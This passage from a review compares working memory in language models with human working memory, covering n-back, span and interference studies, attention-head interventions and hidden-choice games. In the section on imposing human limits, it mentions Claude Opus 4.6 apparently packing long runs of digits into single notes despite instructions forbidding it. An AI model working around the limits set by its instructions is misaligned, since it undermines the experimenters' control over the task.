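Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, let researchers test whether a model handles visual and verbal material differently, as people do in Baddeley's theory. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a spatial n-back task, in which an X moves around a grid and the model says whether it is in the same square as N steps earlier. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B got the same sequences either as rows of text characters or as pictures, and a similar model that cannot read images got the text version.

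The text-only model did best, the vision-language model reading text came next, and the vision-language model looking at pictures did much worse. With pictures, it missed many matches even at 1-back, and its d' was close to zero at 2-back and 3-back. Two other pairs of models showed the same ranking. To check whether the model could read the pictures, Liang and colleagues asked it for the row and column of the X in a single grid. It got 77 to 82 per cent right with pictures and 53.5 to 70 per cent with text. Difficulty reading the pictures therefore does not explain the gap between the two formats, although a model that misplaces the X about one time in five will make some errors when comparing two grids. Text may be easier because the model can match two identical rows of characters without working out where the X is.

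As in Hu and Lewis's study, the models tended to do 1-back. On every trial, Liang and colleagues recorded how much more probability the model gave "match" than "no match", then checked whether this difference agreed best with a comparison one, two or three steps back. It agreed best with one step back, whatever the instructions. So the poor scores at 2-back and 3-back do not measure how many locations the models can hold.

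The models did better on larger grids, although larger grids have more squares to tell apart. Gong and colleagues had found the same in GPT-3.5. On a small grid, the X often returns by chance to a square it has recently visited, which creates more lures, and Liang and colleagues found that the model separated matches from lures less well than from other non-matches. On the smallest grid, three squares by three, the model answered "no match" almost every time in more than half of the lists. Text length cannot explain the effect of grid size, because each picture takes up the same number of tokens on every grid.

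The results show no sign of a separate visual store, but the study did not add the verbal load needed to test for one.

### Spans beyond human limits

Psychologists do not regard the n-back task as the best measure of working memory. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models a wider set of tests, using 30 versions of the instructions for each. In simple span tests, the subject repeats a list of digits, forwards or backwards. Complex span tests add other work between the items. In operation span, the subject alternates between checking a sum and seeing an item to remember, until it is time to recall the items. Reading span replaces the sums with sentences that the subject judges as sensible or nonsensical.

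They also tested two other executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and change their plans. In the flanker task, the subject responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the rest. X and C call for one response, and V and B for another. B B C B B is difficult because the outer letters call for the wrong response. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the subject sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and learns after each card whether the choice was right. The rule changes without warning. This table gives the share of correct answers in each test.

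| Test | People (rough estimate) | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 0% | 99–100% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0% | 0–83% |
| Operation span | 53% | 92–99% |
| Reading span | 48% | 66–98% |
| 1-back | 98% | 76–99% |
| 2-back | 91% | 68–89% |
| 3-back | 75% | 67–85% |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | about 95% | about 40–60% |
| Card sorting, instructions as for people | 77% | 12–32% |

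The models were much better than people at repeating what they had read. They did worse when they had to rearrange the list. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, repeated 50 digits perfectly but reversed 15 digits correctly only 18 per cent of the time. Larger models had longer spans on average.

The comparison with people is approximate because de Langis and colleagues took the human figures from earlier publications that used different procedures, and the backward span figure comes from a study of elderly people. The n-back scores need particular care because a model that always answered "no match" would score 67 per cent if a third of the letters were matches, as in Gong and colleagues' lists. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68 per cent at 2-back and 67 per cent at 3-back. Qwen 2 72B scored only 78 per cent at 1-back, a task it did perfectly in Hu and Lewis's study, so the wording or the form of the answer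 must account for part of the difference.

*CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with people, includes more models that fail simple tests. On average, the models repeated nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. But they correctly reversed a list of only three digits 61 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. Three digits are easy to keep track of, so many of these errors probably come from trouble with the instruction to reverse. The models also scored lower than people on operation span, but those that had passed a preliminary check on lists of three did not. In the 2-back task, both models and people accepted lures more often than other non-matches. But the models also answered "match" to 33 per cent of ordinary non-matches, compared with 7 per cent for people. A sense that a letter had come up recently would not explain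 those errors. *CogBattery* warns that none of its span scores measures capacity, because the models still have the list in their input.

The models did much worse on the other executive functions. In card sorting, with the instructions people receive, none of the six models beat the one-third accuracy expected from picking one of the three rules at random for every card. When De Langis and colleagues explained the best strategy step by step, the highest score among the six rose to 52 per cent, still well below the human 77. People typically err by continuing to use the old rule after it has changed. The models seldom did so, because they seldom settled on a rule. Their accuracy also fell as the conversation grew longer. People with larger working memories tend to control their attention better, but a large span brought no such benefit in these models.

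### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

In Wang and colleagues' study of ten memory tasks, people could repeat an average of 6.88 digits. All nine models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, repeated lists of 20 digits, the longest they were given. Most models could also repeat 19 or 20 digits in reverse order, compared with an average of 5.90 for people. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, reversed about nine.

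Their n-back scores were less uniform. People averaged 87 per cent on 1-back, 2-back and 3-back combined, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 93. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32 per cent and one version of Qwen3 30B scored exactly zero, though both had repeated 20 digits without error. Random guessing would get some letters right, so the Qwen model almost certainly misread the task or answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. The published score combines the three levels, so we cannot tell from it whether the stronger models got worse as N rose.

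Two models in this study had versions with and without written reasoning. On n-back, Qwen3 8B scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 99.6 without, while Qwen3 30B scored 100 per cent with reasoning and zero without. Qwen3 30B's advantage from reasoning reversed in a task that asked the models to keep track of where several people lived as some of them moved house. The version without reasoning kept track of ten people, while the reasoning version averaged 4.56, below the human figure of 6.79. The two versions may differ in more than their written reasoning, but neither result looks like a change in how much a model can hold.

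De Langis and colleagues found similarly mixed results in older models. Written reasoning raised one model's accuracy on conflicting letters in the flanker task from 47 to 91 per cent, and another's from 64 to nearly 99, though the models wrote hundreds of words to name a letter that people identify in under half a second. It did not reliably improve reading span or backward digit span. In card sorting, one model did not improve, while another reached 47 per cent with the instructions people receive, well below people's accuracy. Some models kept writing without reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to think step by step but to give its answer before its reasons, so the reasons could help only with later letters.

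### Making a model forget like a person

Wang and colleagues tried to give models human limits so that they could stand in for human students or users. Telling a model to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment barely changed its digit span. Reminding models that people have limited memory affected a few of them, and the digit span of the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B fell from 20 to 4.34. That model can repeat 20 digits when asked normally, so its lower score reflects the instruction to imitate forgetting.

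They also built a version in which the model could save only four short notes, following Cowan's estimate of four chunks, and then had to answer from the notes alone. This brought most models' scores on many tasks closer to people's. But Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled 20 digits, perhaps by fitting long runs of digits into single notes, although the instructions forbade it.

The models recalled about as much as people did, but their errors were still different. When people got a digit list wrong, their answer had the right length 55 per cent of the time. Models that had only the reminder about limited memory gave an answer of the right length in 87 per cent of their errors, usually with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with four notes often left off the end of the list.

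*Centaur* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including a digit-span test with 472 participants and 97,012 key presses. In the training text, the digits appear in full just before the participant's key presses. The model could therefore read the digits that participants had to remember, so it had to learn when people forget but did not have to remember anything itself.

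Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised theories for each task. Its developers at first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, though they later softened this claim. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) replies that it is on the way to a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". For example, a model trained on human responses, as Centaur was, could reproduce the average human digit span perfectly without explaining why people stop at about seven.

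### Load or misunderstanding?

The models that most clearly misunderstood the task were the weak ones that did 1-back under every instruction and the version of Qwen3 that scored zero. The vision-language models' failures at 2-back and 3-back also count as misunderstanding, because their answers agreed best with a 1-back comparison. The near-random scores in card sorting also have little to do with load, since the models could still read all the earlier feedback.

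Drift is harder to classify, because Gemma 2 27B lost track of the task rather than the letters, and its own wrong answers helped cause this. But it drifted sooner at 3-back than at 2-back, so the size of N played some part. A person who lost track of the instructions halfway through a list would also be showing a working memory weakness, in the part Baddeley called the central executive.

The decline in Llama 3.1 70B is the best evidence for an effect of load. The model was doing the right task, and the lists had 24 letters at every level, so longer text cannot explain the errors. The model still has access to every letter, but it has more trouble picking out the one exactly ten places back. Backward digit span shows a similar pattern. Models that can reverse short lists make errors on longer ones, though they copy far longer lists forwards without error. On present evidence, models get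 worse when they have to select or rearrange more items, but repeating more items has almost no effect on their accuracy at the lengths researchers have tried.

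## Is the limit caused by interference between items, as in people?

When Llama 3.1 70B chose the wrong letter in the 10-back task, the right one was still in its context window, so a small store can't explain the mistake. People who accept a lure in the n-back task have also remembered the letter, but confused its position. Psychologists usually attribute this to interference, in which similar items compete when the person tries to use one of them. Language models may err for the same reason, or their attention may simply go to the wrong place.

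### Two explanations for the same mistake

On the precision account, a model fails because it spreads its attention too widely over the earlier letters. Suppose the letter N places back scores 3 points higher than every other letter. Its share of the attention is then

1 / (1 + K × e⁻³)

where K is the number of other letters. That comes to 80 per cent with 5 other letters but only 50 per cent with 20. The model reads a blend of the right letter and its neighbours, and if a lure is among them it may answer "match".

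In the interference account, attention reaches the right letter, but the activations at the current position also carry traces of other recent letters that distort the decision.

Both accounts predict errors on lures, so error counts can't distinguish them. On the precision account, the model should attend to the wrong letters when it answers wrongly, and concentrating its attention should prevent many errors. On the interference account, the model should attend to the right letter even when it answers wrongly, and removing the other letters' content should prevent more errors than concentrating attention does.

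### Old values that interfere with new ones

Psychologists distinguish proactive interference, in which older memories disturb newer ones, from retroactive interference, in which newer memories disturb older ones. In a case of retroactive interference, someone who has learned to pair "blanket" with "village" may struggle to recall "village" after learning to pair "blanket" with "rubber".

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. The task is like reading a hospital log that lists a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, among heart rate and oxygen readings, and reporting the last blood pressure. The models read a shuffled stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and had to give the latest value in each. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400,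 so the longest streams held 18,400 entries.

Each time the number of values doubled, whether from 6 to 12 or from 200 to 400, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 values, all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero, while the large ones were still fairly accurate. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category.

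Longer streams also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the text length fixed. Each of the 46 categories received 125 or 350 values, and the number of categories the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, got nearly everything right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5 per cent when it had to report all 46. Text length alone can't explain that fall. But each category had the same number of outdated values in both cases, so this version measures the effect of having more to report, not the effect of more competition for each answer.

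In another version, Wang and Sun joined several words into one value, such as "AppleOrangeBanana". With ten words in each value, no model reached 40 per cent, and with forty words most were close to zero. They compare this with the word-length effect in people and conclude that every kind of load draws on one limited capacity. The comparison is loose, because the human effect is disputed and a model that has found the right ten-word value must still copy all ten words correctly.

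When the values came in a fixed sequence instead of a shuffled one, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied between models, then collapsed. So part of the difficulty in the shuffled version may be finding the latest value, although Wang and Sun designed the task to make that easy.

People can set outdated information aside when told to. Wang and Sun tested whether models can too by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. The wrong answers now clustered on the values just before the instruction. When asked to state first where the answer would be, models correctly replied that it was at the end, but then made as many mistakes as before. In three of four comparisons, versions of a model that write out their reasoning did no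 better than versions that don't.

Wang and Sun found one trick that improved accuracy. They inserted a made-up exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant supplied them, then added a new request. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values as it had previously done with 30 to 45, though its accuracy still declined as values accumulated.

Wang and Sun cite experiments by Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) in which people's recall of the newest item stopped getting worse after a certain number of earlier items. The models showed no such plateau. Nobody could keep 46 changing values in mind without notes, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. *Learning to Forget* (2026), which proposes a sleep-like training process to counter this kind of interference, attributes it to the way attention works, since every position in the key-value cache takes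 part in every attention calculation and the model cannot exclude the outdated ones.

### Whether old disturbs new more than new disturbs old

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Both questions followed the same text, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the question. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 per cent with three values per category to 3 per cent with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96 per cent with 50 values per category, and fell to 25 per cent with 300.

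Each model's score was the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188 points. All 39 models scored higher on first values, by an average of 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of that gap across models. Older material therefore disturbed newer material more than the reverse. In comparable tests on people, retroactive interference, in which newer material disturbs older material, is usually stronger, though long practice on the first material can reverse this.

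The models consistently scored higher on first values than on latest ones, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The stream opened with one value for each of the 46 categories, so the first values may simply have been easier to find than the latest ones, which were scattered among outdated values. The gap also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0.

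A model would score 22.0 if it answered everything correctly with three values per category and nothing correctly with ten or more. Such an early collapse looks more like a failure to give usable answers than a gradual build-up of interference. In 42.5 per cent of all errors on latest values, the model gave no value. The published scores are also inconsistent, because GPT-5 and o1 have the same score on first values even though GPT-5's accuracy with 300 values was 38 per cent and o1's was 100 per cent.

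Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the two kinds of interference have different causes. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size did not reliably predict recall of the latest ones, and the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.21). However, the sizes of commercial models are estimates, and some are implausible. For example, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family, is listed with the same 1,760 billion weights as the full GPT-4.1. Chattaraj and Raj also accept that a single process with two weak points could produce the same results.

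### Why n-back errors lean towards recent items

In these streams, old values intrude on new ones, whereas in the n-back task models err towards recent letters. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. When the right answer is the latest value, every wrong value from the same category is older, so errors within that category can only favour older values. In 3-back, two letters are more recent than the right one, and either can intrude.

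The amount of competing material also affects which wrong answers models give. In a later version of their paper, Wang and Sun report that errors come from just before the latest value when each category has few values, but shift towards the earliest values when there are hundreds. An n-back list has only 24 letters, so this pattern would suggest errors that lean towards recent items.

Chattaraj and Raj's results fit less well. With three values per category, wrong answers about the latest value came mostly from the start of the stream, and moved towards the middle as the stream grew. A category with three values has only two wrong ones, so its errors give little information about position. Still, errors moved in different directions in the two studies as the load grew, and neither study examined the models' attention to find out why.

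### Dispersed attention in very small networks

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed the precision account for models after training transformers small enough to inspect. Most current language models are built on transformers, but the main version in this study had one layer with a single attention head and nothing else. Gong and Zhang trained 50 copies for each N on lists of 24 letters.

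At the start of training, each position spread its attention almost evenly over the earlier letters. Over time, attention gathered on the letter N places back, and a network was more accurate at positions where it had gathered more. Gong and Zhang measured the spread with entropy, which for one position is

H = −Σ a(j) log a(j)

where a(j) is the share that letter j receives. H is 0 if one letter receives everything and 2.08 if eight letters receive equal shares. Summed over the whole list, entropy rose with N while accuracy fell.

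Gong and Zhang concluded that dispersed attention might cause the capacity limit. They linked this to a theory of human working memory in which the limited resource is attention, not storage. But they did not test the idea by changing attention in a trained network. Most of their networks with two layers or several heads also scored above 95 per cent at every N. They cautioned against direct comparisons with large pretrained models.

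In an October 2026 study, Gong found why one layer is a special case. A single attention layer outputs a weighted average of letters. An average with fixed weights cannot show whether two letters are the same, so the network has to signal a match by shifting its attention. With two layers, the first can copy the letter from N places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters directly. The d' of one-layer networks fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back, while that of two-layer networks that learned their own position codes stayed above 6 at every N.

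Even in the one-layer networks, imprecise attention explained little of the decline. Gong measured how clearly each of 300 networks separated the correct position from its neighbours. This margin did not shrink steadily as N rose, and it was almost unrelated to d'.

### Mixed-up items in pretrained models

The pretrained models in Gong's study have between 6 and 48 layers, more than enough to copy a letter and compare it. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had already reported the same puzzle in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They found that a two-layer transformer could learn working memory tasks perfectly, but a varied set of pretrained models got worse as the load rose, and their errors were biased towards recent items.

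Xiong and colleagues found that the models' activations represent several items at once in overlapping form, so answering correctly depends on suppressing the irrelevant items, not simply copying the one needed. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed some of the information about which letters had appeared, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between overlap and errors would have been.

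They also found that models with better working memory did better on standard benchmarks, and they compare this with the link between working memory and general intelligence in people. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports a similar link. The fifteen leading models it tested repeated digits almost perfectly but did far worse when they had to reverse them, and the models that reversed better also did better on two tests of abstract reasoning. In contrast, de Langis and colleagues found no association between working memory and problem-solving benchmarks, though their six models are too few to rule one out. The correlations are hard to interpret because larger or better-trained models tend to do better on most tests. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested could reverse 19 or 20 digits, so the sharp drop on reversed digits is not universal.

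### Where the error arises

Gong set out to test the two accounts against each other in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion weights. After three solved lists, each model read a new list with the correct answers to earlier letters filled in, so that its own mistakes could not lead it to switch to an easier task, as some models did in Hu and Lewis' study. Median d' fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, models typically accepted 79 per cent of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches.

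Gong looked for the attention heads that do the task by running each model on two lists that differed in one letter, which changed the right answer. Gong then copied one head's output from one run into the other. A head counted as important if this alone moved the model most of the way to the other answer. Usually, one head had a much larger effect than the others.

Gong then checked where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. The heads counted as on target if they gave the line with the correct letter at least as much attention as either neighbouring line. By this measure, they were off target in a median of 16 per cent of misses at 2-back, 7 per cent at 3-back and 8 per cent at 4-back. In the other misses, the heads sometimes attended to the right letter but passed on the wrong answer, and sometimes passed on the right answer, which later layers then lost.

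Some models are exceptions to the medians. In Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model, attention was off target in 68 per cent of misses at 2-back and 51 per cent at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so five heads may not represent this model well. The test is also lenient, since a line can receive a small share of attention and still receive more than its neighbours.

In more than 90 per cent of the errors where models accepted lures, they attended more to a neighbouring line than to the correct one. This seems to support the precision account, but Gong argues that the heads search by content and attend to wherever the current letter appeared before, which on a lure trial is the lure. A model could still answer correctly if it used information about how far back that letter was.

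To find out whether the models had this information, Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from a model's activations. Given a random true match and a random lure, the models' preference for "match" was stronger for the true match 63 per cent of the time at 2-back and 58 per cent at 3-back, where chance is 50. The probe ranked the two correctly almost 100 per cent of the time at 2-back and 98 per cent at 3-back. Even when a model had accepted a lure, the probe identified it as a lure 95 per cent of the time at 2-back and 86 per cent at 3-back. The models' activations therefore contained the position of the matching letter, but this information had little effect on their answers.

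A probe can find information that does not affect the model's behaviour, so Gong also changed the models' calculations and measured the effect on d'. To sharpen attention, Gong enlarged the differences between attention scores before the model turned them into shares. For example, two positions with shares of 73 and 27 per cent would get 82 and 18 per cent instead. To reduce competing content, Gong found the directions in the activations that encode which letter is present, then halved that information for every earlier letter except the target. The table gives the median effects.

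| Change to the model | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten attention in the same heads | −0.32 |
| Halve the letter information of all non-target letters | +0.60 |
| Do the same to a random part of the activations of equal size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
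| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Halving the competing letter information helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent, while hits barely changed. With this help, Qwen2.5 14B reached a d' of 3.38 at 3-back, higher than the 2.42 it scored at 2-back without help.

Gong explains the difference between the interventions with a simple model of the decision:

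d' = (S + B) / √(D² + Z²)

S is how far the true signal separates matches from non-matches. B is the shift that competing letters cause, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the random spread from competing letters, and Z is the spread from everything else. With invented values of S = 3, B = −1, D = 1.5 and Z = 1, d' is 1.11. Halving the competing content halves B and D, which raises d' to 2.0. Sharpening a few heads removes only the competing content those heads let in, and many other heads let in some too. Under the formula, removing all the competing content would also work better than removing half, but in the experiment it worked less well (+0.46).

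These interventions distinguish the accounts less clearly than the gap between 0.05 and 0.60 suggests. Sharpening moves attention towards the position that already scores highest, which on lure trials is usually the lure, so it could not have corrected those errors. The removal blurs every letter except the target, so the experimenter has to know which letter that is, and the model is given part of the answer. This would also help a model that read from the wrong position. The probe is stronger evidence against the precision account because it shows that the models had the positional information they needed when they accepted a lure.

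### How close this is to the human cause

Interference theories of human working memory similarly hold that items remain available but compete when a person has to use one, and that this competition causes lure errors. Gong points out that behaviour alone cannot show whether a person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. In a model, researchers can observe and change both steps. The evidence for interference is therefore more direct in these models than in people, where researchers infer it from patterns of errors.

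Gong also studied a narrow range of models. They are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, and the newest family dates from 2024. Chat versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 7 billion weights showed the same decline, but Gong did not repeat the internal analyses on them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98 per cent on the n-back task in Wang and colleagues' study, and nobody has shown that its remaining errors arise in the same way. Gong's paper is a recent preprint that covers only streams of letters, and other groups have had little time to check it.

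Xiong and colleagues suggest that biological and artificial systems may share the computational challenge of selecting relevant information despite interference. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that they share a mechanism. Training the two-layer networks on the task removed the interference, so attention does not inevitably cause it. Models also respond to interference differently from people. Instructions to forget barely help them, their accuracy on updated values shows no plateau, and older values interfere more than newer ones.

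A model can show as much interference as people do, but for a different reason. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) tested models that imitate people remembering statements from a conversation. When the software deleted stored statements at random, some models matched people's overall accuracy, their gain from hearing a statement twice and their loss from interfering material, but did not match people on which statements were hard. People also mistook false statements for ones they had heard, which all but the smallest models rarely did.

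## Can a model keep a hidden choice in mind between turns?

In the n-back task and the streams of changing values, the right answer stays in the text, and a model fails by selecting or using the wrong item. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests therefore examine the context window, not working memory. It proposes a stricter test in which the model chooses something and keeps it secret, as a person does when thinking of a number, so the answer never appears in the conversation.

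An agent's private state is information it has chosen or worked out and keeps between turns without showing it in the conversation. Language models mostly fail tests of private state when they receive only the visible conversation. They do much better when the software also stores their choice as text the user doesn't see, and by late 2026 some developers' software did this by default.

### What can survive from one turn to the next

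Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the model replies "I have one". On the next turn, the model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, and the key-value cache adds no other information. The only randomness is in sampling tokens, which become part of the text. So a model cannot pick at random between 3 and 8, reply "I have one" in both cases, and later recover which number it picked, because its activations are the same either way.

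A model can keep to a hidden choice without storing it if it can work out the same choice again on each turn. If the request always leads a model to 7, it will arrive at 7 on the next turn too. The choice can even vary between conversations if it depends on something visible in the conversation. In hangman, for example, a model might always settle on "planet" after drawing six blanks and on "apple" after drawing five.

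A model that writes out reasoning before its reply has another option. It can write "I'll take 3" in the reasoning, which the user may not see. The choice then survives if the software includes that reasoning in the context window on the next turn. (Whether a model also represents words that it never writes anywhere is a separate question.)

### Ten probabilities that should add up to one

Huang and colleagues began with a number game. The user tells the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. The experimenters write the next reply themselves, in which the model says it has done so. The user then asks, for example, "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", and the model must answer yes or no. The experimenters asked each of the ten questions 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation.

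An honest player who has chosen a number says yes only when the question names that number. The probability of a yes to question i is therefore the probability P(i) that the player chose i, and

P(1) + P(2) + … + P(10) = 1

This holds for a player who always chooses 7, and for one who chooses all ten numbers equally often. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, said yes this many times in the 200 trials of each question:

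| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

Dividing the total by 200 gives GPT-4o a sum of 1.085, with a standard error of about 0.06, which is compatible with 1. Of the other 16 models, only Llama 3.1 8B (0.98) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) were close to 1. Eleven had sums below 0.05, meaning they denied almost every number, and seven of those had a sum of exactly zero. Three were in between: o3-mini at 0.205, Llama 3.1 70B at 0.465 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 0.64. The published sum for o1-mini is −0.005, which is impossible for a sum of frequencies, so at least one entry contains an error.

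Success did not follow model size or release date, since the May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored zero. The August version did not keep to a sum of 1 when the range changed. Its sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, 1.6 with five, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty. A sum of 2.18 means that, on average, it accepted more than two of the three numbers as the one it had in mind. So its good result with ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

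A sum of 1 at every range would not show that a model remembered anything. Each conversation contains only one question, so a model could choose a new number after reading the question, answer honestly, and still give yes answers that add up to 1. A model that always chose the same number would also reach 1. When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, GPT-4o accepted 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials and 6 in 8.5 per cent, and the sum over all numbers was 0.985. A model that recomputed "seven" each time would produce almost exactly these figures. Huang and colleagues compare this bias with that of people, who also favour seven when asked to name a number.

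The failures also have two possible explanations. The experimenters wrote the reply that claims a number, so the model never had a turn in which to choose one. If it had no number in mind, "no" was the correct answer to all ten questions, and the instruction to answer only yes or no kept it from explaining this. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the models estimate the chance that a guess is right, which is one in ten, and give the more likely answer. Both explanations imply that the models held no number, but under the first, the zeros result from the script rather than from a false answer by the model.

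### The yes-no game

The second game is a better test of whether a choice lasts, because all the questions come in one conversation. The model "thinks of" an object, and the user asks up to 250 questions comparing it with 60 reference objects in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The model fails as soon as its answers rule out every possible object, for instance by agreeing that its object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat.

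A player with a definite object in mind needs only one comparison per question, but a player without one has to check every new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues predicted that models would behave like the player without an object and eventually contradict themselves. GPT-4o mini did so in all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average. In 13.5 per cent of its games, GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself.

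To find the cause, they gave GPT-4o extra help in three further versions of the game.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games without contradiction | Mean questions before contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 74.6 |
| The correct rankings of the objects | 3% | 55.3 |
| The chosen object, stated at every step | 21% | 68.3 |
| Both | 27.5% | 87.8 |

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of games when the text named the object at every step, leaving it nothing to remember. Naming the object raised the pass rate by 7.5 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 200 games in each condition, and the contradictions came slightly earlier on average. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the main obstacle is keeping a consistent object in mind. If it were, naming the object should have removed most of the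 failures.

Occasional wrong comparisons explain the results better. Suppose a player makes a mistake on a small share e of the questions, and every mistake produces a contradiction. The probability of answering 250 questions without a contradiction is then (1 − e)^250. A pass rate of 13.5 per cent corresponds to an error on 0.8 per cent of questions, and a pass rate of 21 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A person who remembered the object well could easily make that many mistakes, particularly as the questions mix five properties and some comparisons, such as whether a bicycle is harder than a brick, are not obvious. The game is so long that it detects rare mistakes of any kind, not only memory failures.

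The contradictions are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4o had no object in mind when nobody stated one. The argument about activations is a stronger reason to doubt that it did.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

The third task adapts a mathematical magic trick. The user tells the model to think of four numbers and then to rearrange and discard them in a fixed routine, without ever seeing them. If the player makes no mistakes, the last number left always equals one that the player set aside earlier. This is one possible run:

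| Instruction | What the player has in mind |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 2 5 7 4 |
| Add the same four again at the end | 2 5 7 4 2 5 7 4 |
| Move the first number to the end | 5 7 4 2 5 7 4 2 |
| Put the first three somewhere in the middle | 2 5 5 7 4 7 4 2 |
| Set the first number aside | 5 5 7 4 7 4 2 (aside: 2) |
| Put the first number somewhere in the middle | 5 7 4 5 7 4 2 |
| Discard the first number | 7 4 5 7 4 2 |
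| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 4 5 7 4 2 7 |
| Discard the second number and move the first to the end, five times | 2 |

After the routine, the model must report both the remaining number and the one it set aside. Eleven models that answered without writing out any reasoning gave a matching pair in between 0 and 26 per cent of 150 trials, and Llama 3.1 405B did best. A twelfth, GPT-4.1, has no score because it often refused, replying that the user had supplied no numbers. Huang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but it describes the conversation fairly, since the experimenters had again written all the replies in which the model claimed to have numbers.

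Written reasoning helped a lot. Models that do not reason by default scored between 3 and 33 per cent when told to think step by step. Among models trained to reason at length, o4-mini scored 36 per cent, o3-mini 96.7 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 100 per cent. Huang and colleagues do not regard this as memory. The models used the written reasoning as scratch paper, and since the conversation contained no numbers, they could invent four numbers at the last turn and work through the whole routine there. The test can't detect this, because it counts any matching pair as a success, including two sevens from a model that did no arithmetic. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a seven.

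### A proof that needs one more condition

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a mathematical argument that chat models must fail at such tasks. In hangman, the host picks a secret word and draws a blank for each letter, the player guesses letters, and the host fills in the right ones. A public-only agent is one whose reply depends on nothing except the visible conversation. If H(t−1) is the conversation so far and x(t) is the new message, the reply y(t) is a draw from a distribution

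π( · | H(t−1), x(t))

Baldelli and colleagues set two requirements for a good host. All its replies must follow the rules for one fixed secret word, and at least two words must still fit the conversation until the guesses determine the answer. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

The proof uses two words that fit everything so far, such as "planet" and "jungle" after six blanks and no guesses. The player then guesses the letter P. The host must say yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "jungle". The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent replies from the same distribution and cannot always answer correctly in both.

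There seems to be a counterexample, an agent that always plays "planet". It draws six blanks, says yes to P and no to J, and answers every guess according to that word. Other six-letter words also fit the conversation until the guesses exclude them. The agent uses only the visible text, yet it appears to satisfy both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them. The proof doesn't apply to it because its secret is never "jungle", so the second of the proof's two cases never occurs.

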